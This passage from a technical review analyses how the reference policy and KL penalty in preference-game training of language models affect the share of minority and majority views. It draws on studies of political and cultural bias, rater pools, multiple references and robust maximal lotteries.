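One weakness of the method is that answers can change with the wording of a question. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) therefore put each of 239 political statements to their models in 72 versions, which combined paraphrases, a negation and a reversal of the statement with 12 different instructions. They sampled 30 answers to each version, or 2,160 per statement. A model whose answers are split between agreeing and disagreeing scores near zero, whereas with a single question it might appear to have a firm opinion.

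*Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) gave models a German questionnaire that matches voters with parties. The models leaned toward left-wing parties, the larger ones more strongly, and their positions shifted with the language of the prompt. So the share a reference policy gives a view may also differ between English and German.

Pretrained models are especially hard to measure. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) notes that they often produce incoherent text or ignore the instructions, and that this noise can make a political lean look weaker than it is. For example, if a pretrained model agrees with a statement 80% of the time when it follows the question, but half of its answers are random, it will agree only 65% of the time overall. A chat model with the same opinion that always followed the question would seem to lean twice as far from an even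 split.

The reference share in the equilibrium formula is the probability that the model expresses a view when a user asks for something. Even a perfect survey score would not measure this, because a model that selects "agree" on a questionnaire may avoid the subject when it writes advice. Studies that classify free-form responses come closer to measuring it.

### Pretrained and supervised versions of the same model

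Ziaei tested the pretrained Llama 3.1 70B and the successive Tulu 3 models built from it by supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each model received short descriptions of real respondents to the World Values Survey in twelve countries and predicted how each person had answered six questions. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers. A ratio of 1 means the predictions vary as much as the real answers do.

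Five of the countries, including the United States and Germany, belong to the group that psychologists call WEIRD: Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.

| Version | Exact predictions | Distance from real answers | Spread ratio, WEIRD countries | Spread ratio, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 50.3% | 0.52 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After SFT | 51.2% | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
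| After DPO | 49.7% | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Final | 50.6% | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Nearly all the narrowing happened during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, and it was much greater outside the WEIRD countries. Preference training restored only a little of the variation. The pretrained model's predictions varied more than the respondents' answers, and some of that excess may be noise. Its answer distributions were still the closest to the respondents' of any model in the study.

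This gives developers choosing a reference a reason not to treat the supervised model as a neutral starting point. The evidence is indirect, however, because the models were imitating described people, whereas a reference policy normally answers without imitating anyone. All prompts were in English, and none of the four versions was more accurate than always giving the most common answer to each question, which is right 52.6% of the time. The pattern is also not universal, since the gap between the two groups of countries never exceeded 0.08 in the Qwen 3.5 9B family.

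One of the six questions, whether a man can be justified in beating his wife, shows why a narrower spread can be deliberate. GPT-4o predicted "never justifiable" for every respondent, while the average answer in Kenya was 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Few developers would want a reference policy that expressed the other views as often as people hold them.

A second comparison between pretrained and supervised models concerns the political leaning of their training data. Ceron and colleagues sampled documents from the data behind three open models and used language models to classify each as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by the widest margin in the data for supervised fine-tuning. To give a sense of scale, the last column of the next table uses the two-response formula to show what share of raters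 would have to prefer the right-leaning response before the model produced it more often. This calculation assumes that a reference expresses left and right positions in the same ratio as the documents.

| Training data | Use | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Raters needed at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of OLMo 3 | 1.77 | 55.7% |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 2.27 | 58.2% |
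| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 2.55 | 59.4% |
| Dolci Instruct SFT | Supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 3 | 6.28 | 68.4% |

The assumption is crude, because only about 5% of the pretraining documents and 2.5% of the later ones were left- or right-leaning, and a supervised model still retains what it learned in pretraining. The classifier also missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones in both validation sets, so the true ratios may be higher. Still, Ceron and colleagues found that the stances in the training documents correlated strongly with the models' stances across eight policy issues (r = 0.88). The correlation appeared in most of the pretrained models as well as the later versions.

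That seems to conflict with Rozado's finding, reported in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, that chat models lean left while their pretrained versions are comparatively neutral. Noise could explain much of the difference, because random answers pull a pretrained model's measured position toward the center, and Ceron and colleagues averaged over far more answers. Both findings are compatible with a modest lean after pretraining that supervised fine-tuning makes stronger or easier to detect.

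The direction of the change depends on the model and on how the change is measured. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) compares the pretrained OLMo 2 7B with three later versions. Later training moved the model closer to respondents in the World Values Survey but, before statistical calibration, farther from respondents in two other survey collections. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examines whether models favor a culture's norms or an individual's preference when the two conflict. Instruction tuning moved Llama and, slightly, Qwen toward individual preference, while it moved DeepSeek and Mistral toward cultural norms. A developer therefore can't infer a reference policy's leanings just from knowing whether it is a pretrained or a supervised model.

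The views a reference policy carries depend heavily on the examples used to fine-tune it. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same pretrained models on two popular datasets and tracked their free-form answers to 550 questions about contested topics. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. On immigration, training a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and responses, hardly changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised that of a supportive one by 15 points.

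Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat had this effect because its responses came from GPT-3.5, which tended to give noncommittal answers. If so, a reference policy's leanings can come from another company's model. As in the examples with three responses, a larger share of neutral answers also helps whichever of the other two positions does better against them.

### The model that writes the candidates

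A skewed model can also affect the result before any penalty applies. Developers usually ask raters to choose among responses that a language model has generated. If those responses all express the same outlook, developers can't learn from the choices how raters view other outlooks.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw everyday requests, such as a message from someone struggling with a loss, and chose among four responses. Three of the responses were curated by hand and differed in their values. Many of the requests contrasted traditional and religious values with secular and rational ones, or survival values, which emphasize security, with self-expression values.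 Preferences varied widely within every country.

The team then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, their responses clustered at the secular and self-expressive end. Only 41% of people's preference scores fell within the models' range. The other 59% were more traditional or more survival-oriented than any model's average. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted toward traditional and survival values.

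Raters usually see no more than four responses at a time. When Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses from one model, on average only 15% of the sets included a response with traditional values, and 30% included one with survival values.

Zhang and colleagues do not report reference shares, but these figures allow a rough estimate. If a view appears in 15% of sets of four independent samples and has the same share on every request, it appears in about 4% of individual samples. If its share varies between requests, the average is higher, but it cannot exceed 15%. The corresponding range for survival values is 8.5% to 30%. If one of these models were the reference in a two-view contest at τ = 0.1, the traditional view would need 82% of the raters to become the more common answer with a reference share of 4%, or 67% with a share of 15%.

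Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues separates the effect of the candidate responses from that of the raters. They took prompts from PRISM, a dataset with unusually varied raters, and replaced the human choices with those of a GPT-4o judge. For each of the four values, the judge always picked the response that fit it better, so there was no rater disagreement. They then used these choices to train or prompt two Llama models in four ways, including DPO and a form of reinforcement learning.

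With ordinary candidates, the same judge preferred the fine-tuned models to the originals only slightly more often than chance, even though 21 different models had written the candidates. When a single model instead wrote four responses at once, with an instruction to represent diverse values, the win rates rose to about 70–90%. The models could express all four values, but they rarely did so under ordinary sampling.

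None of these methods was a preference game, but the problem comes from the data, so it should affect a game too. Collecting more votes on pairs of responses that share an outlook won't help, however representative the voters are.

The reward model that turns raters' choices into a training signal may also be skewed. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Llama with ones built on Gemma by having them score every token in the vocabulary as a response to a prompt. The two groups reward different values, and the differences trace back to the log-probabilities of the pretrained models. The differences persisted when the researchers trained new reward models on each base, using the same source and amount of preference data.

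Preference models may have the same problem, since Munos and colleagues built theirs by prompting a language model to choose between summaries and then refining it on human choices. The work on reward models did not test preference models. By the formula, an inherited bias that shifts the estimated vote by two percentage points would change the log odds by 0.02/τ, which multiplies the odds by 1.2 at τ = 0.1 and by 12 at τ = 0.008. A weaker penalty therefore amplifies any bias in the preference model, though it reduces the influence of the reference's bias.

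### The starting point of training

Training usually starts from the reference policy, so if it stops before reaching the equilibrium, the model may keep some of its original leanings.

Bhatia and colleagues measured how far several methods move a model's stances. They took models that had already been through supervised fine-tuning and trained them on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, with PPO, DPO and SimPO. PPO is the standard algorithm for reward-based RLHF and includes a KL penalty. DPO also uses a reference policy, but SimPO does not. The table shows how much the probability of each stance changed, in percentage points.

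| Topic | Stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| | Neutral | −5 | −13 | −10 |
| Immigration | Support | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| | Neutral | −10 | −12 | −17 |
| Climate change | Support | +20 | +1 | +27 |
| | Neutral | −18 | −10 | −24 |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training rarely changes the values set by supervised fine-tuning. That fits many entries, but a rise of 27 points is not small. SimPO, the only method without a reference, moved support the most on all three topics, as we would expect if a reference limits how far training moves a model. But this comparison doesn't test τ, because the three algorithms differ in other ways, and none of them searches for the equilibrium of a preference game.

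They attribute the small changes to the preferred and rejected responses in standard datasets expressing nearly the same mix of values. Raters pick the clearer or more helpful of two answers that take the same side. If the data contain comparisons across views but quality alone decides them, the vote between views in the formula comes out near 50–50, and the equilibrium keeps the reference's odds at any τ. If the data contain no such comparisons, the vote between views is whatever the preference model happens to output.

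When Bhatia and colleagues built a synthetic dataset whose preferred and rejected responses did take different positions, preference training could reshape the model's values, though different algorithms gave different results on the same data. So a skew that survives training does not prove that the penalty was too strong, because the preferred and rejected responses may not have differed in the positions they took.

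### Who the raters are

When some raters contribute more comparisons than others, a group's weight in the formulas is its share of the comparisons, not its share of the raters. Zhang and colleagues describe three open datasets, including Community Alignment, which they collected. The averages per rater are calculated from their totals.

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
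| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Average comparisons per rater | 1,473 | 18 | 65 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Choices linked to individual raters | No | Yes | Yes |
| Raters in subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | None | 473, from the US and UK | 2,215, from five countries |

Slocum and colleagues tested their separate entropy weight on the HH-RLHF dataset. Zhang and colleagues class its pool of 115 people as unrepresentative. Even a representative pool of that size would include two or three members of a group that makes up 2% of the population. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), citing earlier work, describes the raters employed by Anthropic, which released HH-RLHF, as largely white crowd workers. The dataset does not link choices to individuals, so nobody can work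 out from it how any group voted.

UltraFeedback's labels come from a language model, not human raters. A preference function fitted to them estimates which response that model would label as better. An equilibrium policy trained on such data can still be hard to beat when the same model is the judge, but the theorems about majorities and minorities then don't apply to people.

The makeup of the rater pool matters most when the pool shares the reference policy's skew. Suppose 40% of the public prefers view B, but only 20% of raters do, and the reference policy gives B 10% probability. At τ = 0.1, the equilibrium gives B 0.55%. Correcting only the rater pool raises this to 3.9%, and correcting only the reference policy, to 40%, raises it to 3.2%. Correcting both raises it to 20%, which is still half of B's share of the public. Correcting only one skew leaves most of the shortfall because the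 two skews multiply in the odds.

### What the game experiments measured

Munos and colleagues ran the main test of the regularized preference game on a language model, using summaries of Reddit posts, and measured overall quality. Their preference model, trained on 92,820 human comparisons, matched human choices on the test set about 78% of the time at its best, against 76% for a reward model of the same size. Because the reference policy was also the starting point for training, the results don't show which effects came from regularizing toward it and which came from starting there.

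Munos and colleagues would have preferred to have people judge the finished models, but used PaLM 2 Large, a much larger language model, instead. For each pair of trained models, they drew 2,000 pairs of summaries and counted how often PaLM 2 chose each side. The best game-trained model beat the reference in 98.2% of comparisons and the reward-trained baseline in 59.8%. The baseline beat the reference in 99.0%. They caution that the comparison between the two approaches isn't entirely fair, because the approaches rely on different learned models, and say they did not aim to show that either was superior.

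The published comparisons of game-trained models use only τ = 0.008. If the training preferences had matched PaLM 2's and training had reached the equilibrium, a lead of 48.2 percentage points over the reference would imply KL divergences totaling about 60 nats in the two directions, close to the maximum of 62.5 at this τ. These conditions surely didn't hold exactly, but the figure indicates that the raters' term dominated and the reference had little influence on the outcome.

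Because PaLM 2 was the single judge, the win rates also can't show how well the policies served people with minority preferences. PaLM 2 may have favored the summaries that most people like, or those that suit readers like the ones in its training text, and the win rates would look the same in both cases. The human comparisons used to train the preference model presumably contained disagreements, but Munos and colleagues did not report results by rater or group.

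### The missing test by rater group

No study appears to have trained a language model in a preference game at several values of τ, the regularization strength, and reported how each group of raters fared. Existing experiments each cover part of this. Ye and colleagues varied the regularization strength, but their judge was a single preference model, and their offline method did not train to the equilibrium. Brodkey and colleagues compared groups under NLHF, but the options were four coffees rather than a language model's responses.

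*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) comes close to measuring how the KL penalty affects each group, though in reward-based RLHF. In one experiment, models learn to continue reviews for two artificial groups. The majority cares only about brevity, and the minority wants continuations that are both brief and positive. The experiment varies the minority's share of the population and scores the trained models separately for each group. However, the paper lists only one KL weight, 0.05, for this experiment, so the results show how the outcome changes with the size of the minority but not with the strength of the penalty. The groups also agree about brevity and differ only on positivity, which makes them easier to satisfy together than people with opposing views.

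*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) derives a minimum for how much worse a minority does under ordinary reward-based RLHF than under a policy trained on its preferences alone. This minimum is proportional to 1/τ², where τ is the KL weight, so it shrinks quickly as the penalty grows. Because both policies carry the same penalty, they approach the reference as τ grows and the gap between them closes, even if the reference almost never produces what the minority wants. The smaller minimum therefore doesn't show that a strong penalty protects the minority. The welfare guarantee whose benchmark moves with the penalty has the same problem.

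For two opposing views, the formula predicts that the log odds at equilibrium differ from the reference's log odds by (p − ½)/τ. Researchers could test this by measuring the reference share of each view on a set of contested prompts, training at several values of τ, and plotting the change in log odds against 1/τ. At equilibrium, the points should fall on a straight line whose slope is the majority's margin above one half. A flatter line would suggest that training stopped early or that the preference model's estimate of the majority's share was too low. Some runs would have to start from one model and use another as the reference, to separate the effect of the penalty from that of the starting point.

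Community Alignment could supply the votes. It links choices to individual raters, and 2,582 of its prompts have at least ten raters each. Ten votes are too few to test the formula one prompt at a time, because the standard error of an evenly split vote is 16 percentage points, and an error of that size changes the predicted odds by a factor of almost five at τ = 0.1. Pooling a hundred prompts with similar splits would reduce the error to 1.6 points and the factor to about 1.2.

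## Ways to change the reference or its weight

So far, the reference has been a single model that stays fixed throughout training. Developers can reduce its influence by setting separate weights for the entropy and anchor terms. They can also replace the reference during training, combine it with other models, or change the game so that a group's size matters less.

### Replacing the reference during training

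The simplest scheme is to train to the regularized equilibrium, make the result the new reference, and repeat. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) describes COMAL, an algorithm that works this way and is meant to reach the equilibrium of the game without the KL penalty.

With two responses, each round adds (p − ½)/τ to the log odds from the previous round, so k rounds at strength τ have the same effect as one round at τ/k. Suppose 80% of raters prefer A, τ is 0.5, and the original reference gives A a probability of 10%. A's log odds start at −2.2 and rise by 0.6 each round, so A overtakes B in the fourth round.

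Tiapkin and colleagues instead propose a proximal-point method that keeps the original reference. Each round solves a game with the usual penalty of strength τ for moving away from the reference and a second penalty for moving away from the previous round's policy. The second penalty slows each step, but the method still converges to the same regularized equilibrium as before, because that penalty is zero once the policy stops changing. In the two-response game, if the second penalty is ten times as strong as the first, each round closes about 9% of the remaining gap in log odds.

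The table shows A's probability under each scheme, calculated from the formulas.

| Rounds | Each result becomes the new reference | Original reference plus a second penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 16.8% | 10.5% |
| 4 | 55.1% | 11.8% |
| 6 | 80.3% | 12.6% |
| 10 | 97.8% | 13.8% |
| 50 | Practically 100% | 16.8% |

Replacing the reference removes its skew against the majority, but also the protection that skew gave the minority. After six rounds, B has 19.7%, almost exactly its share of the raters, but after ten it has only 2.2%. The number of rounds controls the reference's influence, as τ does, so a developer who wanted the policy to match population shares would have to stop at a different round for each prompt. If the reference had given B 10% instead of 90%, B would have 1% after four rounds.

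The original reference's influence lasts longest where raters are closely divided. At τ = 0.5, a 51–49 majority adds only 0.02 to the log odds per round, so it needs 110 rounds to overcome reference odds of 9 to 1.

A developer could also replace only part of the reference, by making each round's reference a weighted geometric mean of the current policy, with weight θ, and the original model, with weight 1 − θ. With two responses, the policy's log odds then settle at the original reference's log odds plus (p − ½)/((1 − θ)τ). This is the ordinary equilibrium with τ reduced to (1 − θ)τ, so partial replacement leads to the same final policy as weakening the penalty by that amount.

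The proximal-point method is instead meant to make training stable. Tiapkin and colleagues' convergence guarantee for plain self-play requires a large enough τ, but adding the second penalty removes that requirement. Their practical version, Nash Prox, replaces the previous round's policy with a moving average of the model's recent weights.

Tiapkin and colleagues tested Nash Prox on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model after supervised fine-tuning, with a larger Gemma model as the judge. Nash Prox won 94.3% of comparisons against the supervised model, 53.4% against a version of DPO that trains on fresh samples, and 56.3% against self-play IPO, which lacks the second penalty. They left out Nash-MD because they estimated that it would need about a thousand GPU-hours per configuration. Because a single model judged every comparison, these win rates don't measure how groups of raters fared. If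 the second penalty brings training closer to the equilibrium, the trained model will more closely reflect the balance that τ and the reference imply, whether or not that balance favors a minority.

### Combining several references

A developer can penalize a policy's distance from several reference models at once, using weights that sum to one. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives the exact solution for reward-based RLHF with this penalty, where earlier work had optimized an approximation. Its key step is to show that the weighted sum of the policy's KL divergences from the references equals the policy's KL divergence from their weighted geometric mean, plus a constant. This mean gives each response a probability proportional to the product of the references' probabilities for it, each raised to the power of that reference's weight.

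The solution is then the same as in ordinary RLHF with the geometric mean as the reference. The same substitution works in the preference game because the identity involves only the penalty.

The paper also reverses the divergence, using KL(π_ref ‖ π) instead of KL(π ‖ π_ref). This penalizes a policy for failing to produce what the references produce. The weighted sum then reduces to a single divergence from the arithmetic average of the references.

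The two averages can give a minority view very different probabilities. Suppose one reference expresses a view 50% of the time, another expresses it 0.1% of the time, and both have equal weight. The arithmetic average gives the view 25%. The geometric mean gives it about 3%, because averaging the log odds lets the very low share pull the result down. Under the ordinary penalty at τ = 0.1, the view would need support from 61% of the raters to become the more common answer if the reference were the arithmetic average, and 84.5% if it were the geometric mean.

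Even the 3% holds only if both models word each view the same way. The geometric mean is taken over exact responses, so it keeps only the wordings that the references share. If each model expresses the view in two equally likely wordings and they have only one in common, the view falls to 1.6%, or to zero if they have none in common. A developer might add a second reference trained on another community's writing to protect that community's views, but the geometric mean would discard much of that protection if the new model phrases those views in its own way.

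With the geometric mean, a response gets zero probability if any one of the reference models gives it zero, while with the arithmetic average, one model's support is enough to keep it. The geometric mean is therefore useful for excluding a dangerous instruction that only one poorly filtered model would produce, but harmful when it excludes a view that only one model has learned to express.

The direction of the penalty matters too, even with a single reference. Repeating the equilibrium derivation with the reversed divergence gives

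π*(y) = τ π_ref(y) / (Z − P(y ≻ π*)),

where Z again makes the probabilities sum to one. The table compares B's probability under the two penalties when 80% of raters prefer A and τ is 0.1.

| Reference share of B | Ordinary penalty | Reversed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.55% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 4.7% | 14.0% |
| 90% | 31% | 29% |

The difference grows as the penalty weakens. With an even reference and τ = 0.008, the reversed penalty leaves B with 1.3%, while the ordinary one leaves it with almost nothing. As τ falls, a losing response's probability shrinks exponentially under the ordinary penalty but only in proportion to τ under the reversed one, because the reversed penalty grows without limit as the probability of any response the reference produces approaches zero. This helps every losing response that the reference produces, including ones that almost all raters reject.

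The reversed penalty may also need more data. In the paper's guarantees for reward-based RLHF, the shortfall in the penalized objective shrinks like 1/n with n comparisons under the ordinary penalty, but like 1/√n under the reversed one. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that learning is always slower under the reversed penalty.

### Models that anchor to one another

Several organizations might each train a model on their own raters' preferences while also learning from one another's models. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, asks whose preferences such a network ends up serving. In each round, every model takes one KL-regularized step, in which its responses compete with an opponent's while it must stay close to a reference. The reference and the opponent can each stay fixed or move with the current policies of the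 models that model observes. A moving reference is the geometric mean of those policies, and a moving opponent is their arithmetic mean.

Vojnović illustrates the four combinations with a central model, two outer models and three possible responses. The rewards below represent each model's preferences.

| | Response C | Response O | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central model | 6 | 0 | 0.3 |
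| Each outer model | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The central model strongly favors C, while the outer models mildly favor O. All three have the same τ and start from uniform policies. Each outer model places 20% of its attention on the central model and the rest on itself. The central model places 30% on each outer model and 40% on itself.

| Reference | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Own, fixed | Fixed | Each model follows its own preferences, and they disagree |
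| Shared, moving | Fixed | All three converge on C |
| Own, fixed | Shared, moving | Each model keeps its own mixture, and they disagree permanently |
| Shared, moving | Shared, moving | All three concentrate on O |

When the reference is shared, a model's weight in the outcome is its influence divided by its τ. A model's influence is the long-run fraction of time that a random walk spends at it, where each step moves from the current model to one it observes. In the example, the central model has an influence of 25% and each outer model has 37.5%.

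With a fixed opponent, the network maximizes the weighted sum of rewards. The central model contributes 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 in favor of C and the outer models 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 in favor of O, so C wins. With a moving opponent, only the probabilities of winning comparisons matter. The central model prefers C to O with probability 0.998, and the outer models prefer O to C with probability 0.73. Weighted by influence, O wins 55% of comparisons with C. As in the contrast between RLHF and NLHF, a strong preference can outweigh a larger group only if the method measures how strong the preference is.

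These weights need not reflect how many people each model represents. Vojnović considers a hub that many other models observe. If each of them gives the hub twice as much attention as the hub gives all of them together, the hub has two thirds of the influence, however many other models there are. Its developer could raise its weight further by lowering its τ. With a fixed opponent, scaling up its rewards by a constant factor would have the same effect, and the other developers could not see the change. A minority whose model is the hub could therefore outweigh everyone else, and even a large group would have little influence if other models gave its model little attention.

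With a shared, moving reference, the probability of losing responses can fall toward zero, just as it can when a single model's reference is repeatedly replaced. When the opponent is fixed, one model that never updates is enough to keep every response's probability above zero, provided that every other model observes it directly or through a chain of others. Suppose the central model in the example is a frozen checkpoint that the outer models learn from, and its log odds for C over O are 6. An outer model that gives it 20% of its attention counts its own preference five times, which subtracts 5. The outer model's log odds for C over O are therefore 1, so it answers C 71% of the time and O 26%, although it prefers O.

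Models regularized to separate fixed references do not reach a common outcome. Each model gives every response at least e^(−1/τ) times the probability that its own reference gives it, which is 13.5% of that probability at τ = 0.5. Vojnović proves that if every τ exceeds 0.5, the models converge to a unique set of policies, though the policies generally differ from one another. With weaker penalties, the models may cycle or have several possible end points.

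With only two responses, the opponent's mixture drops out of the formula, so each group's model depends only on that group's votes and the model's own reference, not on other groups' models. Suppose a 20% minority that unanimously prefers B trains its own model at τ = 0.1 from a reference that gives B 10%. That model answers B 94% of the time, compared with 0.55% for a single model trained on the whole population. The minority gains only if its members use that model, so the gain comes from giving groups different models rather than from a fairer compromise within one.

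The training algorithm can also determine whether the reference is fixed or moving. Vojnović points to a multiplayer extension of NLHF by Wu and colleagues (2026). Its stated objective penalizes each policy for diverging from a fixed reference, but the update they analyze penalizes it for diverging from the geometric mean of its opponents. Under Vojnović's classification, the objective leaves each model with its own anchor, while the update creates a shared one.

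Vojnović used three copies of a small language model to test the case of a shared reference and a fixed opponent. Each copy trained on human ratings of a different attribute of the responses, and the central copy had the largest weight. In one run that weight came from a lower τ, and in the other from receiving more attention. The weighted and unweighted sums of the rewards favored different responses on a little over half of the 400 prompts. On those prompts, after 25 rounds, the geometric mean of the three policies favored the response with the highest weighted reward 94% of the time in the first run and 93% in the second.

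The theory predicted the winner better than the speed of convergence. The experiment also tracked the relative probability of two prewritten responses rather than the text the models would generate, and the three copies represented qualities of a response, not groups of people. The experiment supports the formula for the weights but does not show how a real network would treat a minority.

### Protecting the worst-off group

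All of these changes still use the average vote to measure what raters want. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes that measure. It starts from a maximal lottery over existing language models instead of responses. To allow for uncertainty about how large each group is, its robust version chooses the mixture with the best worst case over all opponents and all plausible group sizes. A radius ρ sets how much of the total weight can move between groups. At ρ = 0 the rule is the ordinary maximal lottery, and at ρ = 1 the worst case can put all the weight on any single group.

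In a population where 80% prefer A and 20% prefer B, the robust lottery gives B the following probabilities.

| Radius ρ | Probability of B |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 16.7% |
| 0.5 | 28.6% |
| 0.8 or more | 50% |

B gets nothing until the radius is large enough for its supporters to become a majority. At ρ = 1, the two views get equal probability regardless of group size, so a group with 1% of the population would see its view half the time. The rule protects a minority even when the reference doesn't favor it, but it isn't designed to give proportional shares.

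Khalaf and colleagues applied the robust lottery to votes from LMArena, a public site where users compare the answers of two models, and grouped the voters by the language of their prompts. For the five most contested pairs of models, two randomly drawn language groups favored opposite models 42% to 47% of the time. The ordinary maximal lottery chose Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, while the robust lottery at ρ = 1 mixed it with DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On votes held out from the calculation, a larger radius raised the win rate in the worst-off groups and modestly lowered it in the best-off ones. The same pattern appeared in HUMAINE, another comparison dataset, where the researchers grouped raters by ethnicity.

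This evidence comes from real groups of raters, unlike the evidence from experiments on regularized games. But the method protects only groups that the data identify, and LMArena's public data identify groups only by language. The method involves no training and no penalty for moving away from a reference. Instead, the available models limit the result, because a mixture cannot include a view that none of them expresses.

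A developer could add a KL penalty to the robust rule. In the 80–20 population, suppose the reference gives B 10%, ρ is 1, and the penalty applies only to the chosen policy. Maximizing the worst-case win rate minus τ times the divergence then gives B 50% at τ = 0.1 and 23% at τ = 0.5. The ordinary preference game gives B 0.55% and 5.7% at the same values of τ. Under the robust rule, the reference still pulls the result toward A, but the majority's votes no longer add to that pull.

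### Changing how the game treats risk

The risk-sensitive preference games of Horwitz and colleagues keep the reference penalty but replace the average win rate with a risk measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes. One example is conditional value at risk, which averages over only the worst outcomes, up to a chosen fraction of the total. The equilibrium formula is the same except that risk-adjusted win rates replace ordinary ones.

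Horwitz and colleagues concentrate on risk over the opponent's responses. With two responses, this makes no difference to the equilibrium. As in the ordinary game, A's win rate is higher than B's by p − ½ whichever response the opponent gives. Under the risk measures in these games, adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the result. The risk-adjusted win rates therefore also differ by p − ½, and the two-response formula is unchanged.

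With three responses, accounting for risk over the opponent's response can change the result, but it doesn't necessarily help a minority. In the five-voter example with red, green and blue, a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, scoring each color by its worst matchup gives blue 72.7%, red 26.8% and green 0.5%. Red, the minority's favorite, had 30.6% in the ordinary game. Worst-case scoring nearly eliminates green, which had helped red against blue.

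The framework also allows risk over groups of raters, but this can have the opposite effect to the robust lottery, because the formula applies the risk measure to each response separately, not to the policy as a whole. Suppose we score each response in the 80–20 population by its win rate in the group that likes it least. Supporters of B choose A only when it wins a tie against another A response, so A's score is half the probability that the opponent answers A. Likewise, B's score is half the probability that the opponent answers B. The sizes of the groups no longer matter, but the response the opponent gives more often gets the higher score, and the reference determines which response that is.

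In this example, protecting the worst-off group response by response strengthens the reference's skew in either direction. At τ = 0.5, when the reference gives B 10%, the equilibrium gives B 4.3%, compared with 5.7% in the ordinary game. When the reference gives B 90%, the equilibrium gives B 95.7%, compared with 83%.

Horwitz and colleagues report that their risk-adjusted models had no statistically significant loss in overall win rate and did better on safety. The safety improvement held across harm categories they had excluded from training. Those categories are types of harmful content, so the results don't show whether risk-sensitive training serves raters with minority views any better.

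## Whether regularization protects minorities or entrenches the existing skew

A KL penalty can preserve a minority's view in a model's answers or keep a majority's view out of them, depending on how many raters hold the view and how often the reference policy expresses it. Whether the result counts as protection also depends on what we compare it with.

### Four positions and a missing group

Suppose a user asks whether to turn down a job abroad to stay near aging parents, and 90% of the reference policy's answers favor taking the job while the rest favor staying. The 90% figure is invented, but the lean is in the same direction as the secular, self-expressive skew that Zhang and colleagues found in 21 models.

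Two developers train from this reference at τ = 0.1 with different rater pools. In the first pool, 80% of raters prefer the advice to take the job, and in the second, 80% prefer the advice to stay. The table shows how often the model gives each group's preferred advice.

| Group | Position | Reference share | No penalty | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pool, prefer the job | Majority, favored by the reference | 90% | 100% | 99.45% |
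| First pool, prefer staying | Minority, disfavored | 10% | 0% | 0.55% |
| Second pool, prefer staying | Majority, disfavored | 10% | 100% | 69% |
| Second pool, prefer the job | Minority, favored | 90% | 0% | 31% |

The penalty hardly matters in the first pool, where the raters and the reference agree. In the second pool, where they disagree, the penalty shifts 31 percentage points from the majority to the minority. People who say the penalty protects minorities and people who say it entrenches a skew can both cite this shift as evidence.

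A group with no members in the rater pool adds nothing to the raters' term, so only the reference can represent it. Suppose, for example, that the developer collects no comparisons in a language whose speakers have their own name for a disputed town, and that the reference uses that name 10% of the time. If the raters don't care which name the model uses, it still uses that name 10% of the time. If every rater prefers the other name, it does so only 0.075% of the time. The reference therefore represents a missing group best on questions where the raters have no preference.

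### The argument that the penalty protects minorities

The argument for regularization is that it preserves minority views that would otherwise disappear. Without a penalty, a Condorcet winner takes all the probability. The penalty leaves some probability on every response that the reference can produce.

A theorem shows that, without a KL penalty, the equilibrium always gives the Condorcet winner, the response that a majority prefers to each alternative, if there is one. Such winners are common when there are few responses. Liu and colleagues simulated populations with random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three responses, and majorities formed a cycle in about 6% of them. Without ties, the other 94% have a Condorcet winner. Even when some responses form a cycle, the equilibrium without a penalty may keep only one view. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three responses form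 a cycle but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote, so the equilibrium always gives the fourth.

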